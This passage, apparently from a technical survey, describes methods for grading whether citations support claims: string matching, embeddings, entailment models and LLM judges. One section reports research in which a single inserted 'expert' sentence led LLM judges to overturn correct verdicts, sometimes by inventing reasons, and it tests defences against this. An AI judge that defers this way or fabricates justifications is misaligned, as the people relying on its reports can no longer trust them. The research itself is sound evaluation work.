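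McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested the same weakness in models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their test set, HANS, targets three shortcuts. A model might accept any sentence built from the source's words, any unbroken run of words from the source, or any complete clause inside it. For each shortcut, they generated 10,000 examples from templates, and the shortcut gives the right answer for half of the examples. The first shortcut, for instance, wrongly accepts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor".

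All four models tested were nearly perfect where the shortcuts worked, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% where the shortcuts failed, even though guessing would have given 50%. The training data probably contributed to this, since it contained 2,158 examples that fitted the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data reduced the errors.

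PAWS and HANS test for misleading word overlap, as in line C. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) instead collected paraphrases that share as few words as possible, as in line B. A grader needs to pass both kinds of test, because one that accepts everything would score perfectly on true paraphrases.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its training tends to place texts with similar meanings close together. A similarity check embeds the claim and the evidence as vectors $u$ and $v$, measures the angle between them and passes the pair if the cosine reaches a threshold $\tau$:

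$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\geq\tau.$$

This reduces the paraphrase problem. "Nine-tenths" and "90%" share no characters, but their vectors can be close, so line B may score well. Line C is likely to score well too, because it matches the study's first sentence in topic, structure and all but one word. Changing a single word can reverse whether the evidence supports a claim but barely change the vector.

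Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, tested the two problems against each other in metrics that score translations by comparing BERT vectors. BERTScore matches each word to the most similar word in the other sentence and adds up the cosines. MoverScore matches the two sets of words as a whole, choosing the matching with the smallest total distance.

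BERTScore and MoverScore were designed to improve on word counting, but a regression on translation data showed that both still depended more heavily on shared words than on meaning, as rated by humans. The weights for BERTScore were 0.61 for shared words and 0.27 for meaning, and those for MoverScore were 0.64 and 0.28.

Kaster and colleagues then gave each metric a sentence with two alternatives, a paraphrase that shared few words with it and a copy with its nouns shuffled. Over 1,452 such sets, the metrics gave the shuffled copies clearly higher scores overall. This test is a little unfair, because shuffling can garble a sentence without giving it a new meaning. One copy turned "on lobster dive in California" into "on dive lobster in California", which most readers would take for a slip. On 100 sets from PAWS, where the wrong sentences are fluent, the metrics gave the true paraphrases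 slightly higher scores overall. But those paraphrases also shared most of their words with the original, so the test barely addressed line B's problem.

Newer embeddings have not removed the difficulty. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested several, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, as detectors of unsupported text. It set their thresholds with conformal prediction, a statistical method that guarantees a chosen detection rate. The detectors caught 94% of artificial errors with no false alarms. On three benchmarks of errors that language models had made, the false alarm rates were 100%, 88% and 50%. A grader with a 100% false alarm rate rejects every supported claim. The artificial errors were evidently much easier to distinguish from supported text, so a grader tested only on them would look far better than it is.

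A cosine similarity score is also hard to interpret on its own. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) compared four models' answers to Reddit questions with summaries of people's replies. The average cosine was above 99% for every model, but an entailment classifier labelled only 3% to 9% of answers as following from the summary. Krishnappa and colleagues conclude that the models preserved the meaning in different words.

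Their own examples suggest instead that this way of computing vectors probably gives almost any two English answers a high score. When asked for the strangest unsolved mystery, one model named Amelia Earhart's disappearance. The summary mentioned the pyramids, the Dyatlov Pass, Flight 19 and a missing TV remote, but not Earhart, yet the cosine similarity was 99.52%. A list of office words ("Hello, thanks, please") scored 97.95% against a summary that described the replies in general terms. Pairing each answer with the summary for a different question would show how much of the 99% comes from the method. Low entailment is less surprising here than it would be for citations, because an open question has many good answers. Still, a grader that used these vectors with a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9 would pass almost everything.

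### Does the quotation exist?

A verbatim check tests only whether a quoted snippet $q$ occurs in the source $s$. The exact version requires the same characters in the same order, so it fails on PDF errors such as words split by hyphens, stray spaces, joined letters and different styles of quotation mark. The normalised version applies a clean-up function $N$ to both texts and tests whether $N(q)$ occurs in $N(s)$. *ResearchQA*, whose sources are all PDF papers, uses a matcher that removes every space as a last step and tries again. It uses this matcher instead of embedding similarity because an embedding check can pass an invented quotation on the right topic.

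The ellipsis-tolerant version splits the quotation at each "…" and looks for the pieces separately. Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, needed something similar for a dataset of questions about Canadian statutes. The model that wrote the answers often joined the opening of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied and left out the text between. This is a normal way to quote a statute, but a plain substring check would treat the result as fabricated. Their matcher assigns each quotation to one of six levels:

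- Exact: the characters are identical to a passage in the act.
- Normalised: they match once the program evens out spacing and emphasis marks.
- Cleaned: they match once it also removes quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation.
- Assembled: the quotation consists of separate pieces, all of which occur word for word.
- Partial: at least half of the pieces occur.
- Unsupported: none of these conditions holds.

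Xu and colleagues dropped any question with a quotation in the last two levels. The measured rate of verbatim quotation can depend heavily on which levels count as a match, so it is hard to interpret without the matching rules. When they gave their own small model the statute, 69% of its quotations matched exactly or after changes in spacing, and 80% could be traced when the looser levels also counted. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 45% to 69% when the check allowed normalised and elided matches.

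Looser rules also let in errors. If normalisation deletes all punctuation, "9.0%" and "90%" become the same string. Allowing ellipses is riskier still. Both pieces of "The filter removed … nitrate" appear in that order in the filter study, as do those of "Performance in homes has … been tested". Requiring all the pieces to come from one sentence would reject the first quotation but not the second, which omits only the word "not". A program could guard against this by passing the omitted text to the next grader along with the quotation.

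*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for finding fabricated legal citations, has stricter rules about how a quotation may differ from its source. Only words inside quotation marks count as a quotation, and an ellipsis may only replace intervening text. If a lawyer writes "[W]here" to mark a changed capital letter, the checker leaves that word out of the search. If any other visible part of the quotation is missing from the judgment, the whole sentence fails.

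Another tolerant method, fuzzy matching, accepts quotations that are close to the source even if they don't match it exactly. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses whether research papers are novel, aligns the words of a quotation with the source and computes the ratio $2M/T$, where $M$ is the number of matching words and $T$ is the total in both texts. It accepts a quotation if a confidence score exceeds 0.6. If no quotation passes, it withdraws any finding that an earlier paper refutes a claim of novelty.

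The invented quotation "removed 99% of lead" shares three words with the study's "removed 90% of lead". The two texts have eight words in total, so the similarity ratio is 2 × 3 / 8 = 0.75, and a cut-off of 0.6 would accept the wrong figure.

Counting character edits does not help. Changing 90 to 99 takes one edit and inserting a hyphen and a line break in the middle of "water" takes two, so any threshold that accepts the broken word will also accept the wrong number in the same quotation. Normalisation is safer because it removes only particular kinds of noise.

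Even a perfect verbatim check can establish only that the words appear in the source, so it passes line D. A quotation can even repeat the claim exactly when the source doesn't support it. For example, the HANS sentence "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the words "the actor danced", although the doctor danced. The same could happen if a report quoted "the filter removed nitrate" from a study containing the sentence "Some buyers believed the filter removed nitrate".

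### MAPLE's two gates

Verbatim and similarity checks fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. *MAPLE* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) did this for summaries of clinical trials. Eleven language models were asked to summarise aspects of 152 melanoma trials, such as the dose or the side effects. For each summary, the model also had to cite sentences from the trial's abstract and pick out the phrases in them that a clinician should look at.

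Each phrase $p$ has to pass two gates. The provenance gate is a normalised substring check: the phrase must occur unbroken in one of the cited sentences. The faithfulness gate tests whether the summary reflects the phrase. It compares every word $t$ of the phrase with every run $w$ of one to three words in the summary, using cosine similarity, and requires that enough of the phrase's words find a match:

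$$\frac{1}{|p|}\sum_{t\in p}\left[\max_{w}\cos(t,w)\geq\tau\right]\geq\eta.$$

With the default settings of $\tau=0.7$ and $\eta=0.8$, at least 80% of the phrase's words must have a counterpart in the summary with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more. Matching word by word prevents a long, loosely related phrase from passing on general similarity alone.

In the water filter example, the design would improve on a plain verbatim check. Line D's quotation, "removed 90% of lead from tap water", passes the provenance gate but would probably fail the faithfulness gate, because only one of its seven words, "water", also occurs in the claim. But line C would pass both gates with the same quotation. It contains six of the seven words, which gives a score of 0.86, above the 0.8 threshold even if "lead" and "nitrate" count as a complete mismatch. MAPLE itself uses the gates only to score how well a model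 locates its evidence, and a separate entailment model judges whether the cited sentences support the summary, so this isn't a flaw in MAPLE.

Chu and colleagues varied $\tau$ from 0.60 to 0.80 and $\eta$ from 0.60 to 0.95, one at a time. None of the eleven models moved more than two places in the ranking, and the rank correlation with the default order never fell below 0.97. The average F1 for phrases shifted by 9.5 percentage points with $\tau$ and 3.2 with $\eta$. The researchers conclude that users don't need to tune the thresholds for each dataset.

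That is reasonable for comparing models, but a citation grader has to pass or fail individual claims, and a 9.5-point shift in the average means that many verdicts changed. Switching to another embedding model while keeping $\tau$ at 0.7 raised scores by a further 9.2 points, so a threshold that works with one embedding model can't be assumed to work with another.

They also measured what embeddings add by matching phrases by shared words instead of cosine. The average score fell by 7.5 points, with over 90% of the loss in recall. The drop was 15.1 points for descriptions of how patients were assigned to treatments, which summaries tend to reword, and only 0.8 for whether a trial was blinded, which summaries tend to copy. So embeddings mostly helped with paraphrases like line B. The experiment doesn't show how well cosine matching rejects near-copies like line C, because the models' output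 wasn't meant to include them.

### Where cheap checks are enough

Verbatim checks are good at catching invented quotations. When Xu and colleagues withheld the statute from their small model, it still produced quotations, and string matching could not trace 83% of them to the statute. The check needs no legal judgement and takes far less computation than having a language model reread the statute. Xu and colleagues used it as a first filter on their own dataset, then gave a sample of the answers that passed to a language model to judge whether the reasoning was sound.

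Fuzzy matching can also detect references to works that do not exist. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a program that searched three publication databases for 69,557 references written by language models, taking a median of 1.2 seconds each. The program scores each reference out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and counts it as real if it scores at least 80. It confirmed 40,529 references, or 58%.

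Under these weights, a reference with a real title, the right year and entirely wrong authors scores exactly 80 and passes. So does one with the right authors and year but a title that is only two-thirds similar. The program also labels a genuine work as hallucinated if none of the databases lists it. The score is therefore a good way to choose which references a person should look up, but not grounds for accusing someone of inventing them.

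String checks also give the same result every time, so two groups can compare scores without worrying that a language model judged more strictly on one day than another. In *ResearchQA*, the share of quotations found in the paper ranged from 70% to 85% across eight models, while a language model's ratings of factual accuracy all fell between 4.7 and 5 out of 5. The developers think the wider spread shows that the string check is more informative. It may be, but leftover PDF errors could also create differences between models, for example if some quote from tables more often.

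The results are reproducible only if every input to the check stays fixed, including the downloaded page, the text extractor, the stop-word list and the punctuation rules. Embedding checks also need the same model version and threshold. A developer who saves all of these with the verdicts can rerun the check years later, even if the website has changed.

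## Entailment models and language-model judges

String and similarity checks pass line C because they measure how closely two texts resemble each other. Two other kinds of grader, entailment models and LLM judges, try to assess meaning. An entailment model is a classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another. An LLM judge is a general language model that is given the claim, its evidence and a set of instructions. LLM judges have largely replaced entailment models in citation checking, but several of their scoring rules, and some of their problems, come from entailment models.

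### From a pair of texts to a verdict

In entailment research the evidence is called the premise and the claim the hypothesis. The model reads both together and computes a raw score for each of three labels: entailment (the hypothesis follows), contradiction (the premise rules it out) and neutral (neither). It then converts the raw scores $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(\text{entailment})=\frac{e^{z_E}}{e^{z_E}+e^{z_N}+e^{z_C}}.$$

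Given the whole filter study, an ideal model would label lines A and B as entailment, line C as contradiction and line E as neutral. A citation grader usually needs only $P(\text{entailment})$. It passes the claim if this probability reaches a threshold $\tau$ and fails it otherwise, so contradicted and merely unsupported claims get the same verdict.

A developer can choose $\tau$ by running the model on claims with gold labels. Raising $\tau$ reduces false acceptances and increases false rejections. The best threshold is not necessarily 0.5, because the model's probabilities depend on its training examples, and a model trained on short, simple sentences may be badly calibrated on a legal report.

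### Fitting a long source into a short premise

Entailment models learn from short texts. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024), in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, report that premises in widely used training sets average 16 to 80 tokens. They tested summaries against documents that averaged 439 tokens in one collection and 2,566 in another. Checking claims against web pages raises the same problem of choosing what text the model should read.

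One approach is to split the document into chunks, score each chunk and average the scores. This tends to give long sources low scores. If one chunk out of ten supports the claim with a score of 0.98 and the other nine score 0.02 each, the average is 0.12.

Taking the highest score instead gives 0.98, but the more sentences a page has, the more likely it is that an irrelevant one will score high by chance. If each of 200 irrelevant sentences had an independent 1% chance of a high score, at least one would score high 87% of the time. This method also relies on a single sentence containing all the evidence. In the summaries that Zhang and colleagues examined, 18% to 48% of sentences combined material from several sentences of the document, often far apart.

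InFusE varies the amount of evidence it uses. It ranks the document's sentences by how strongly each entails the claim or is entailed by it, then adds them to the premise one at a time until the probability of "neutral" stops falling. For the claim "The filter removed 90% of lead but did not reduce nitrate", the neutral probability might be 0.70 with only the study's first sentence, 0.05 after adding the second, and 0.08 after adding the third. InFusE would then go back to the two-sentence premise and use its entailment score.

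A variant also splits the claim. In one example, a news summary said that Lufthansa had launched a fresh legal challenge to a pilots' strike, which could lead to the cancellation of more than 1,000 flights. The article supports the first half but doesn't give the number of flights. No sentence in the article scored above 0.61 for the whole claim (the researchers adjusted the scale for readability). After the split, the first half scored up to 7.81 and the second no more than 1.74. The variant uses the lowest of the parts' scores, which fits a definition of support that covers every part of the claim.

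Zhang and colleagues compared the methods by ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful summary scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Guessing gives 50%. These are the averages over seven kinds of summary:

| Method | What the model reads | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document | Large chunks, with scores averaged | 58.7% |
| Best sentence | One sentence at a time, highest score kept | 63.8% |
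| Fixed selection | Five sentences, chosen for strong entailment or contradiction | 62.6% |
| InFusE | A varying number of sentences | 65.8% |
| InFusE with splitting | The same, with the claim split into parts | 66.1% |

The ranking is informative, but none of the scores would be high enough for grading citations. On summaries of chemistry papers, the best method reached only 59%. Splitting helped there, but it lowered the score on one set of short news summaries from 76% to 73%, perhaps because those sentences were already simple. ROC-AUC also doesn't show where to set the threshold a grader needs.

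### Near-copies again

Zhang and colleagues inspected a sample of unfaithful sentences that InFusE had scored close to 1. Most shared nearly all their words with the document and differed only in a few words or in word order, though the paper gives no count. This is the same shortcut that HANS identified in 2019, treating word overlap as support, and it appeared even though the model's training data included VitaminC, which pairs each claim with one sentence that supports it and another that doesn't.

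As with word counts, changing the threshold can't fix this. If a model scores the false line C at 0.95 and the true line B at 0.88, any threshold that passes B also passes C.

### ALCE's citation recall and precision

The best-known scoring rules for citations were built on an entailment model. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced ALCE, a benchmark in which a system answers questions and cites 100-word passages, up to three per sentence. Their grader, an 11-billion-parameter model called TRUE, returns 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. Writing this verdict as $\phi$, and the set of passages cited by sentence $s$ as $C$, citation recall is

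$$\text{recall}(s)=\phi(\text{all passages in } C \text{ joined together},\, s),$$

or 0 if the sentence has no citation. Because the passages are joined, a sentence can pass when the study supplies the lead result and a shop's page the price, which a grid that judges each source separately would not allow.

Citation precision then looks for citations that contribute nothing. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if it fails to support the sentence by itself and the others manage without it:

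$$\phi(c,s)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(C\setminus\{c\},s)=1.$$

A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it scores 0.

Take the sentence "The filter removed 90% of lead in laboratory tests and costs £40", with citations to the study, the shop's page and a general plumbing guide. The three together support it, so recall is 1. Precision takes two more checks for each citation:

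| Citation | Enough alone? | Are the other two enough? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter study | No | No | 1 |
| Shop's page | No | No | 1 |
| Plumbing guide | No | Yes | 0 |

Citation precision is therefore 2/3, which seems right. The plumbing guide is padding.

If we replace the guide with a magazine article that independently reports the 90% lead result but not the price, recall is still 1. The shop's page still scores 1 because no other source gives the price. But the study now scores 0, and so does the article, because either one combined with the shop's page supports the whole sentence. Precision falls to 1/3, although all three sources support part of the sentence and the article corroborates the main finding.

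Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule overlooks partial support. This gap is awkward because they chose not to require a minimal set of citations, reasoning that readers may welcome several sources for an important claim, yet the rule credits a redundant source only if it supports the entire sentence.

The rule is also all-or-nothing. If the shop's page gives the price as £45, recall is 0 and so is the precision of every citation, including the one to the study. The recall verdicts matched human labels 85.1% of the time, and the precision verdicts 77.6%. Precision verdicts are likely to be less accurate because each can depend on three separate calls to the model, any of which can be wrong.

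### What goes into an LLM judge

An LLM judge needs no special training for the task. A developer writes a prompt containing the claim, the evidence and a rubric, and the model returns a verdict. It can process much longer passages than an older entailment model and explain its verdict if prompted.

Thakur and colleagues gave their TREC 2024 judge, GPT-4o, one of the simpler prompts. It contained a sentence and one cited passage, and warned that fluent text may contain slight inaccuracies. It suggested checking whether "according to the citation" could go in front of the sentence, which is a short version of the AIS test. The model had to answer with only "Full Support", "Partial Support" or "No Support".

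The wording of the rubric determines how strict a judge like this is, much as the threshold does for an entailment model. Thakur and colleagues told GPT-4o to use its best judgment when unsure, whereas Onweller and colleagues scored uncertain claims as unsupported. The same model could produce quite different support rates under the two rules.

A binary verdict is easy to act on but treats a sentence with one wrong detail like a complete fabrication. Grades separate the two, but people, too, find it hard to draw the boundary between them. The TREC grades also have no label for contradiction. "The filter removed 90% of lead and 90% of nitrate" would probably count as partially supported and receive half credit, even though the study contradicts the claim about nitrate.

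This set-up also doesn't recognise when several citations support a sentence together. To save money, both the human assessors and GPT-4o judged only the first passage that each sentence cited. The sentence about lead and price could get half credit at best, even if its second citation supplied the price. Thakur and colleagues also tried showing GPT-4o several passages at once, but had the impression that it judged better with one. If that holds for other models, there is a trade-off between showing a judge all the evidence and getting accurate judgements. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that the organisers kept the first-passage rule the following year and replaced GPT-4o with GPT-OSS 120B, which has open weights, so other groups can rerun the same judge later.

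### A detailed rubric: CompareDR

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) published a much stricter rubric in *CompareDR*, a benchmark that compares research reports written by different AI systems. The benchmark checks sources only where a claim could affect the comparison. For each check, the judge receives the quoted claim, a narrow question about it and passages from the body of the retrieved pages. The judge may not rely on its memory or treat the report as evidence.

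The judge returns two verdicts, one on the citation and one on the fact. It bases the citation verdict only on the pages that the report cited, but for the fact verdict it can also use pages found by a later search. If a report cites the filter study for the £40 price and a search then finds the shop's page, the price is supported, but not by the cited study. A separate prompt handles the later search and forbids the judge from changing the citation verdict.

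Both verdicts share four labels: supported, partial, contradicted and insufficient material. The citation verdict adds a fifth for claims with no citation. The first three require the judge to name the passages it relied on. Several rules deal with problems from earlier stages of checking:

- A page that failed to load does not contradict the claim.
- Several passages may support a claim together, but the judge may not fill in a missing step.
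- A source that supports only one component of a claim gives partial support.
- A result obtained under different conditions does not by itself contradict the claim.
- Before judging support, the judge must decide whether the citation's position ties it to this particular statement.

This careful rubric keeps the two verdicts separate, so a bad citation doesn't pass just because the claim is true. The labels are still ambiguous in some cases. Line E has the right metal and figure but the wrong setting, so a judge could defend either "partial" or "insufficient material". "Insufficient material" also covers both a page that never loaded and a page that the judge read in full without finding the claim. The judge can record the difference in a separate field for the limits of the evidence, but anyone counting only the labels would miss it.

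A report on removing alcohol from wine cited a study for the operating temperatures of a piece of equipment called a spinning cone column. The study was about a different process, GoLo, which has no moving parts and runs under different conditions. After a model checked the citation, the report's evidence score fell from 4 to 3 out of 5. But when Wu and colleagues audited the checks more widely, they found that the model had lowered some scores because a source was inaccessible, even though its instructions forbid this.

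It is hard to tell from their main experiment how accurate the checks are. The system chose the same report as a human reviewer, or agreed on a tie, for 69 of 80 pairs, both with and without the results of the source checks. But the reviewer was stating preferences between reports, and a reader can easily prefer a report without noticing that one of its citations describes the wrong machine. Testing the checks would require gold labels for individual claims.

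### How closely judges match people

Three studies made more direct comparisons, and their main agreement figures range from 56% to 90%. The studies' designs differ too much to rank the figures.

The lowest is GPT-4o's 56% in TREC 2024. The distribution of labels shows where it parted from the human assessors:

| Judge (6,742 pairs) | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
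| Human assessors | 40.8% | 24.5% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% |

GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors and gave "no support" about half as often. With half credit for partial support, the average score was 0.64 from GPT-4o and 0.53 from the assessors. Two judges who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree on 34% of pairs, so the observed agreement of 56% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.33.

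Some of the excess leniency was justified. One sentence said Taylor Swift had become less naive and more discerning about romance. The passage quoted a source who called her "way less naive" now. The assessor chose "no support" and GPT-4o chose "partial support", which seems the better answer. The independent re-reading agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original assessors, which suggests that there were other such cases.

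Individual disagreements matter less when ranking systems, because many of them cancel out. When Thakur and colleagues ranked the 45 submissions by average support, the human and automatic rankings had a Kendall correlation above 0.79. If there are no ties, the two rankings agreed on the order of roughly nine in ten pairs of systems. A judge that is good enough to pick the better of two systems can therefore still be unreliable on whether a particular sentence is supported.

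SourceCheckup, a program for checking medical answers, did better. According to *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), its verdicts agreed with the consensus of three US-licensed physicians 88% of the time. A consensus is a more consistent standard than one assessor because individual mistakes have less effect on it. But 88% is raw agreement, and a program that marked every claim as supported could come close to that figure if most of the claims were.

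SourceCheckup also counts a statement as supported if any source in the same answer supports it. This test is easier to pass than one that requires support from the statement's own citation, but it misses statements that are supported only by several sources together. A second, much stricter measure counts only answers in which every statement is supported. If each of ten statements had an independent 90% chance of being supported, only about 35% of answers would pass.

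The strongest agreement is in Chinese law. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives each citation three labels: existence (whether the law or case can be found), fidelity (whether the report describes it accurately) and applicability (whether it supports the claim). Each label is scored from 0 to 1, and the three scores are multiplied. Line D would score 1 for existence and fidelity, because the study exists and the quotation is accurate. Its conclusion about safe water would be an "overextended inference", which scores 0.5 for applicability and therefore 0.5 overall. Half credit is generous for a claim that could mislead someone about their drinking water, but the separate labels show that the problem is applicability.

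A legal expert labelled 837 judgments for comparison. The automatic and human labels matched in 90% of cases, and kappa averaged 0.82 over the six combinations of citation type and label. This agreement isn't explained by the easy task of checking that a law exists, which is a database lookup rather than a judgment by a language model. Kappa is slightly higher, at 0.84, without the two existence checks.

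The expert whose labels served as the standard had also led most of the work on refining the protocol, including its decision rules. A second expert, less involved in the project, labelled the citations to laws independently. Li and colleagues also ran the judge twice on the same items, which gives three kappas to compare:

| Citations to laws | Judge and first expert | First and second experts | Judge, first and second runs |
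|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (137) | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Applicability (204) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

On fidelity, the judge agreed with the first expert more closely than the second expert did. The judge has probably learned the first expert's way of drawing the boundaries, through a protocol that expert helped write, though it could also be very good. The pilot examples were separate from the test sample, so the judge wasn't tested on its training data. But it would probably agree less with a lawyer who draws the boundaries differently, and Li and colleagues describe the figure as agreement with their protocol rather than with legal truth.

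They also had a language model revise each report after receiving either the existence results alone or all three labels. With the existence results alone, the overall citation score rose from 0.74 to 0.81, mostly because the model removed sources that the system couldn't find. With all three labels, it reached 0.89. Since the evaluation uses the same kinds of label as the feedback, some of that gain may come from learning to satisfy the judge.

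### Asking the judge more than once

An LLM judge can give different answers to the same question. In a small test by Wu and colleagues, three models each scored reports on a scale of 1 to 5, then scored them again from identical inputs. GPT-5.5 repeated its exact score 93% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 88% and DeepSeek-v4.1-flash 81%.

A common remedy is to run the judge several times and take the majority. If a judge has a probability $p$ of being wrong on each run, and the runs are independent, the majority of three is wrong with probability

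$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3.$$

For $p=0.1$ this is 0.028, so two extra runs remove almost three-quarters of the errors if the runs are independent. However, runs of the same model on the same text are rarely independent. If the judge overlooks "in laboratory conditions" whenever it reads line E, all three runs will make the same error. Repetition reduces random errors but not consistent misreadings or biases, such as a habit of relying on what the model learned about the topic in training.

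### Deference to an expected verdict

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, found a consistent bias that majority voting does not remove. They studied judges that can use tools such as database queries and web searches to check the work of AI agents. Each judge assessed an item three times without any hint, and the majority became its baseline verdict. It then assessed the item three more times with one added sentence, attributed to a domain expert who had supposedly reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

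Adding this sentence overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had originally got right, depending on the judge and dataset. It affected all four judges on all five datasets. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the sentence, the judge confirmed the 200 rows and passed the work with 99% confidence. With it, the judge ran much the same checks, confirmed the same 200 rows and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but then deferred to the expert and failed the work.

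This was the usual pattern for the two Claude models. A panel of three language models, including Opus 4.7 itself, compared the runs with and without the hint and attributed 67% of Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus 4.7's to this kind of deference. The two open-weight models more often stopped looking early or made up a reason to reverse. In most of the Claude models' harmful reversals, they had already found the evidence, so more of it would not have helped.

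The wording of the hint made a large difference. In a related test with Sonnet 4.6, stating that an error was present swayed the judge far more than asking it to check for one. Confident wording had more effect than hedging, and a domain expert had more influence than an earlier LLM judge. Even a remark from someone who admitted only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. On four of the five datasets, judges were more easily persuaded to fail good work than to pass bad work.

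Only one of the datasets, which involves checking claims on the open web, resembles citation grading, so the 40% figure shouldn't be carried over. But the situation is common in citation pipelines. A keyword filter might reject line B because it lacks "90%", and a developer might pass that result to an LLM judge as "a previous check found this claim unsupported". The judge could then read the study, identify nine-tenths as 90%, and still fail the line. Passing on the observation ("the string '90%' does not occur in the claim") without the verdict would be safer. *CompareDR* runs a similar risk at a later stage, when it gives the scoring judge new evidence along with the judge's own earlier score and prompts it to decide whether to keep that score.

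People may be influenced in the same way. In part of the TREC exercise, assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and they agreed with it 72% of the time, compared with 56% when they didn't see it first. The two conditions covered different topics, so seeing the label may not explain the whole difference, and some assessors may have used it to correct real mistakes. Labels collected this way are still a weak standard for scoring GPT-4o.

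Brown and colleagues tried four defences with Sonnet 4.6. A one-line instruction not to defer to any stated verdict worked best, cutting harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. Requiring the judge to cite specific evidence for each requirement cut them only to 16%, which is discouraging for anyone whose rubric depends on that safeguard.

The instruction also made the judge less likely to correct its mistakes. When the judge's original verdict was wrong, the hint was correct, and the judge switched to the right answer 30% of the time without the instruction but only 12% with it. Whether a pipeline should share earlier verdicts therefore depends on how often they are right. In the experiment they always opposed the judge's first answer, which would be unusual in practice, so finding the best policy for a particular pipeline requires testing with that pipeline's own earlier checks.

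## Real quotations that do not support the claim

A verbatim check passes line D, "The filter makes home water safe", because its quotation, "removed 90% of lead from tap water", is genuine. But a genuine quotation can fail to support a claim in three ways, so whether an LLM judge catches the problem depends on how much of the study it reads.

A quotation is too thin if a reader could accept it and still have no reason to accept the whole claim. It is out of context if it would convince the reader by itself but not when read with the surrounding text. It is selective if the full passage would convince the reader but other passages or sources would change the reader's mind.

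Line D has all three faults. Its quotation doesn't mention safety, it stops just before "in laboratory conditions", and the report ignores the sentence about nitrate. Narrower claims separate the faults:

- Too thin: "The filter removed 90% of lead but did not reduce nitrate", with line D's quotation. The study supports the whole claim, but the quotation covers only the lead.
- Out of context: "The filter removes 90% of lead from tap water", with the same quotation. The quotation matches the claim, but the study's next words limit the result to the laboratory.
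- Selective: "In the laboratory, the filter removes 90% of lead from tap water", with the study's whole first sentence as the quotation. The sentence supports the claim, but suppose two later laboratory studies measured 40% and the report cites neither.

To fix a thin quotation, the writer may only need to quote more of the source, but in the other two cases the writer has to change the claim or add the missing evidence.

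### A statement from a multiple-choice question

In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had GPT-4 answer questions mostly in quotations from web pages, and found a real quotation taken out of context. A user had asked what kind of right the right to property is under the Indian constitution. GPT-4 replied with the quotation "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right". On the web page, this sentence is the first of two statements in a multiple-choice question that asks which of them are correct.

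A page that asks whether a statement is correct does not assert it. The statement happens to be true, since India removed property from its list of fundamental rights in 1978, so checking only the facts would have revealed no problem. But the question could just as easily have contained a false statement, and the quotation would have looked equally convincing.

Of 1,383 citations sampled from these answers, only 3 pointed to a source that supported nothing in the sentence, and all 3 were quotations taken out of context. But quotations made up 82% of the words in the answers, which left little room for a claim to go beyond its source. When GPT-4 wrote freely and a separate program looked for citations afterwards, 34 of 193 citations failed, 5 of them because they took a claim out of context.

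### Fourteen models and four clinical guidelines

Thin quotations are much more common. *Verifiable by Construction*, published in September 2026, measured them in 14 models' answers to 222 clinical questions. A language model wrote the questions from 74 subsections of four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Another model selected the relevant guideline sections for each question, and all 14 models received the same selection. They had to answer in two or three short sentences and attach a short verbatim quotation to every clinical claim.

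The program split each answer into sentences, and a language model kept those that made a clinical claim. The coverage check tested whether each claim had a citation, counting a citation only toward the nearest claim before it. The verbatim check searched the cited section for the quotation. Finally, the program gave an LLM judge the question, the claim and the quotations that had passed, but not the guideline. The judge classified the claim as fully supported, partly supported, unsupported or contradicted by the quotations.

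These are the results for six of the models, as shares of all their claims:

| Model | Claims | Has a citation | Has a verbatim quote | At least partly supported | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% |
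| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% |

A verbatim check alone would rate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 about equally, because both attach a genuine quotation to about 98% of their claims. Nearly all of those quotations are also relevant to the claim. But the quotation covers every point for three-quarters of GPT-5.4's claims, compared with little more than a third of Claude Opus 5's.

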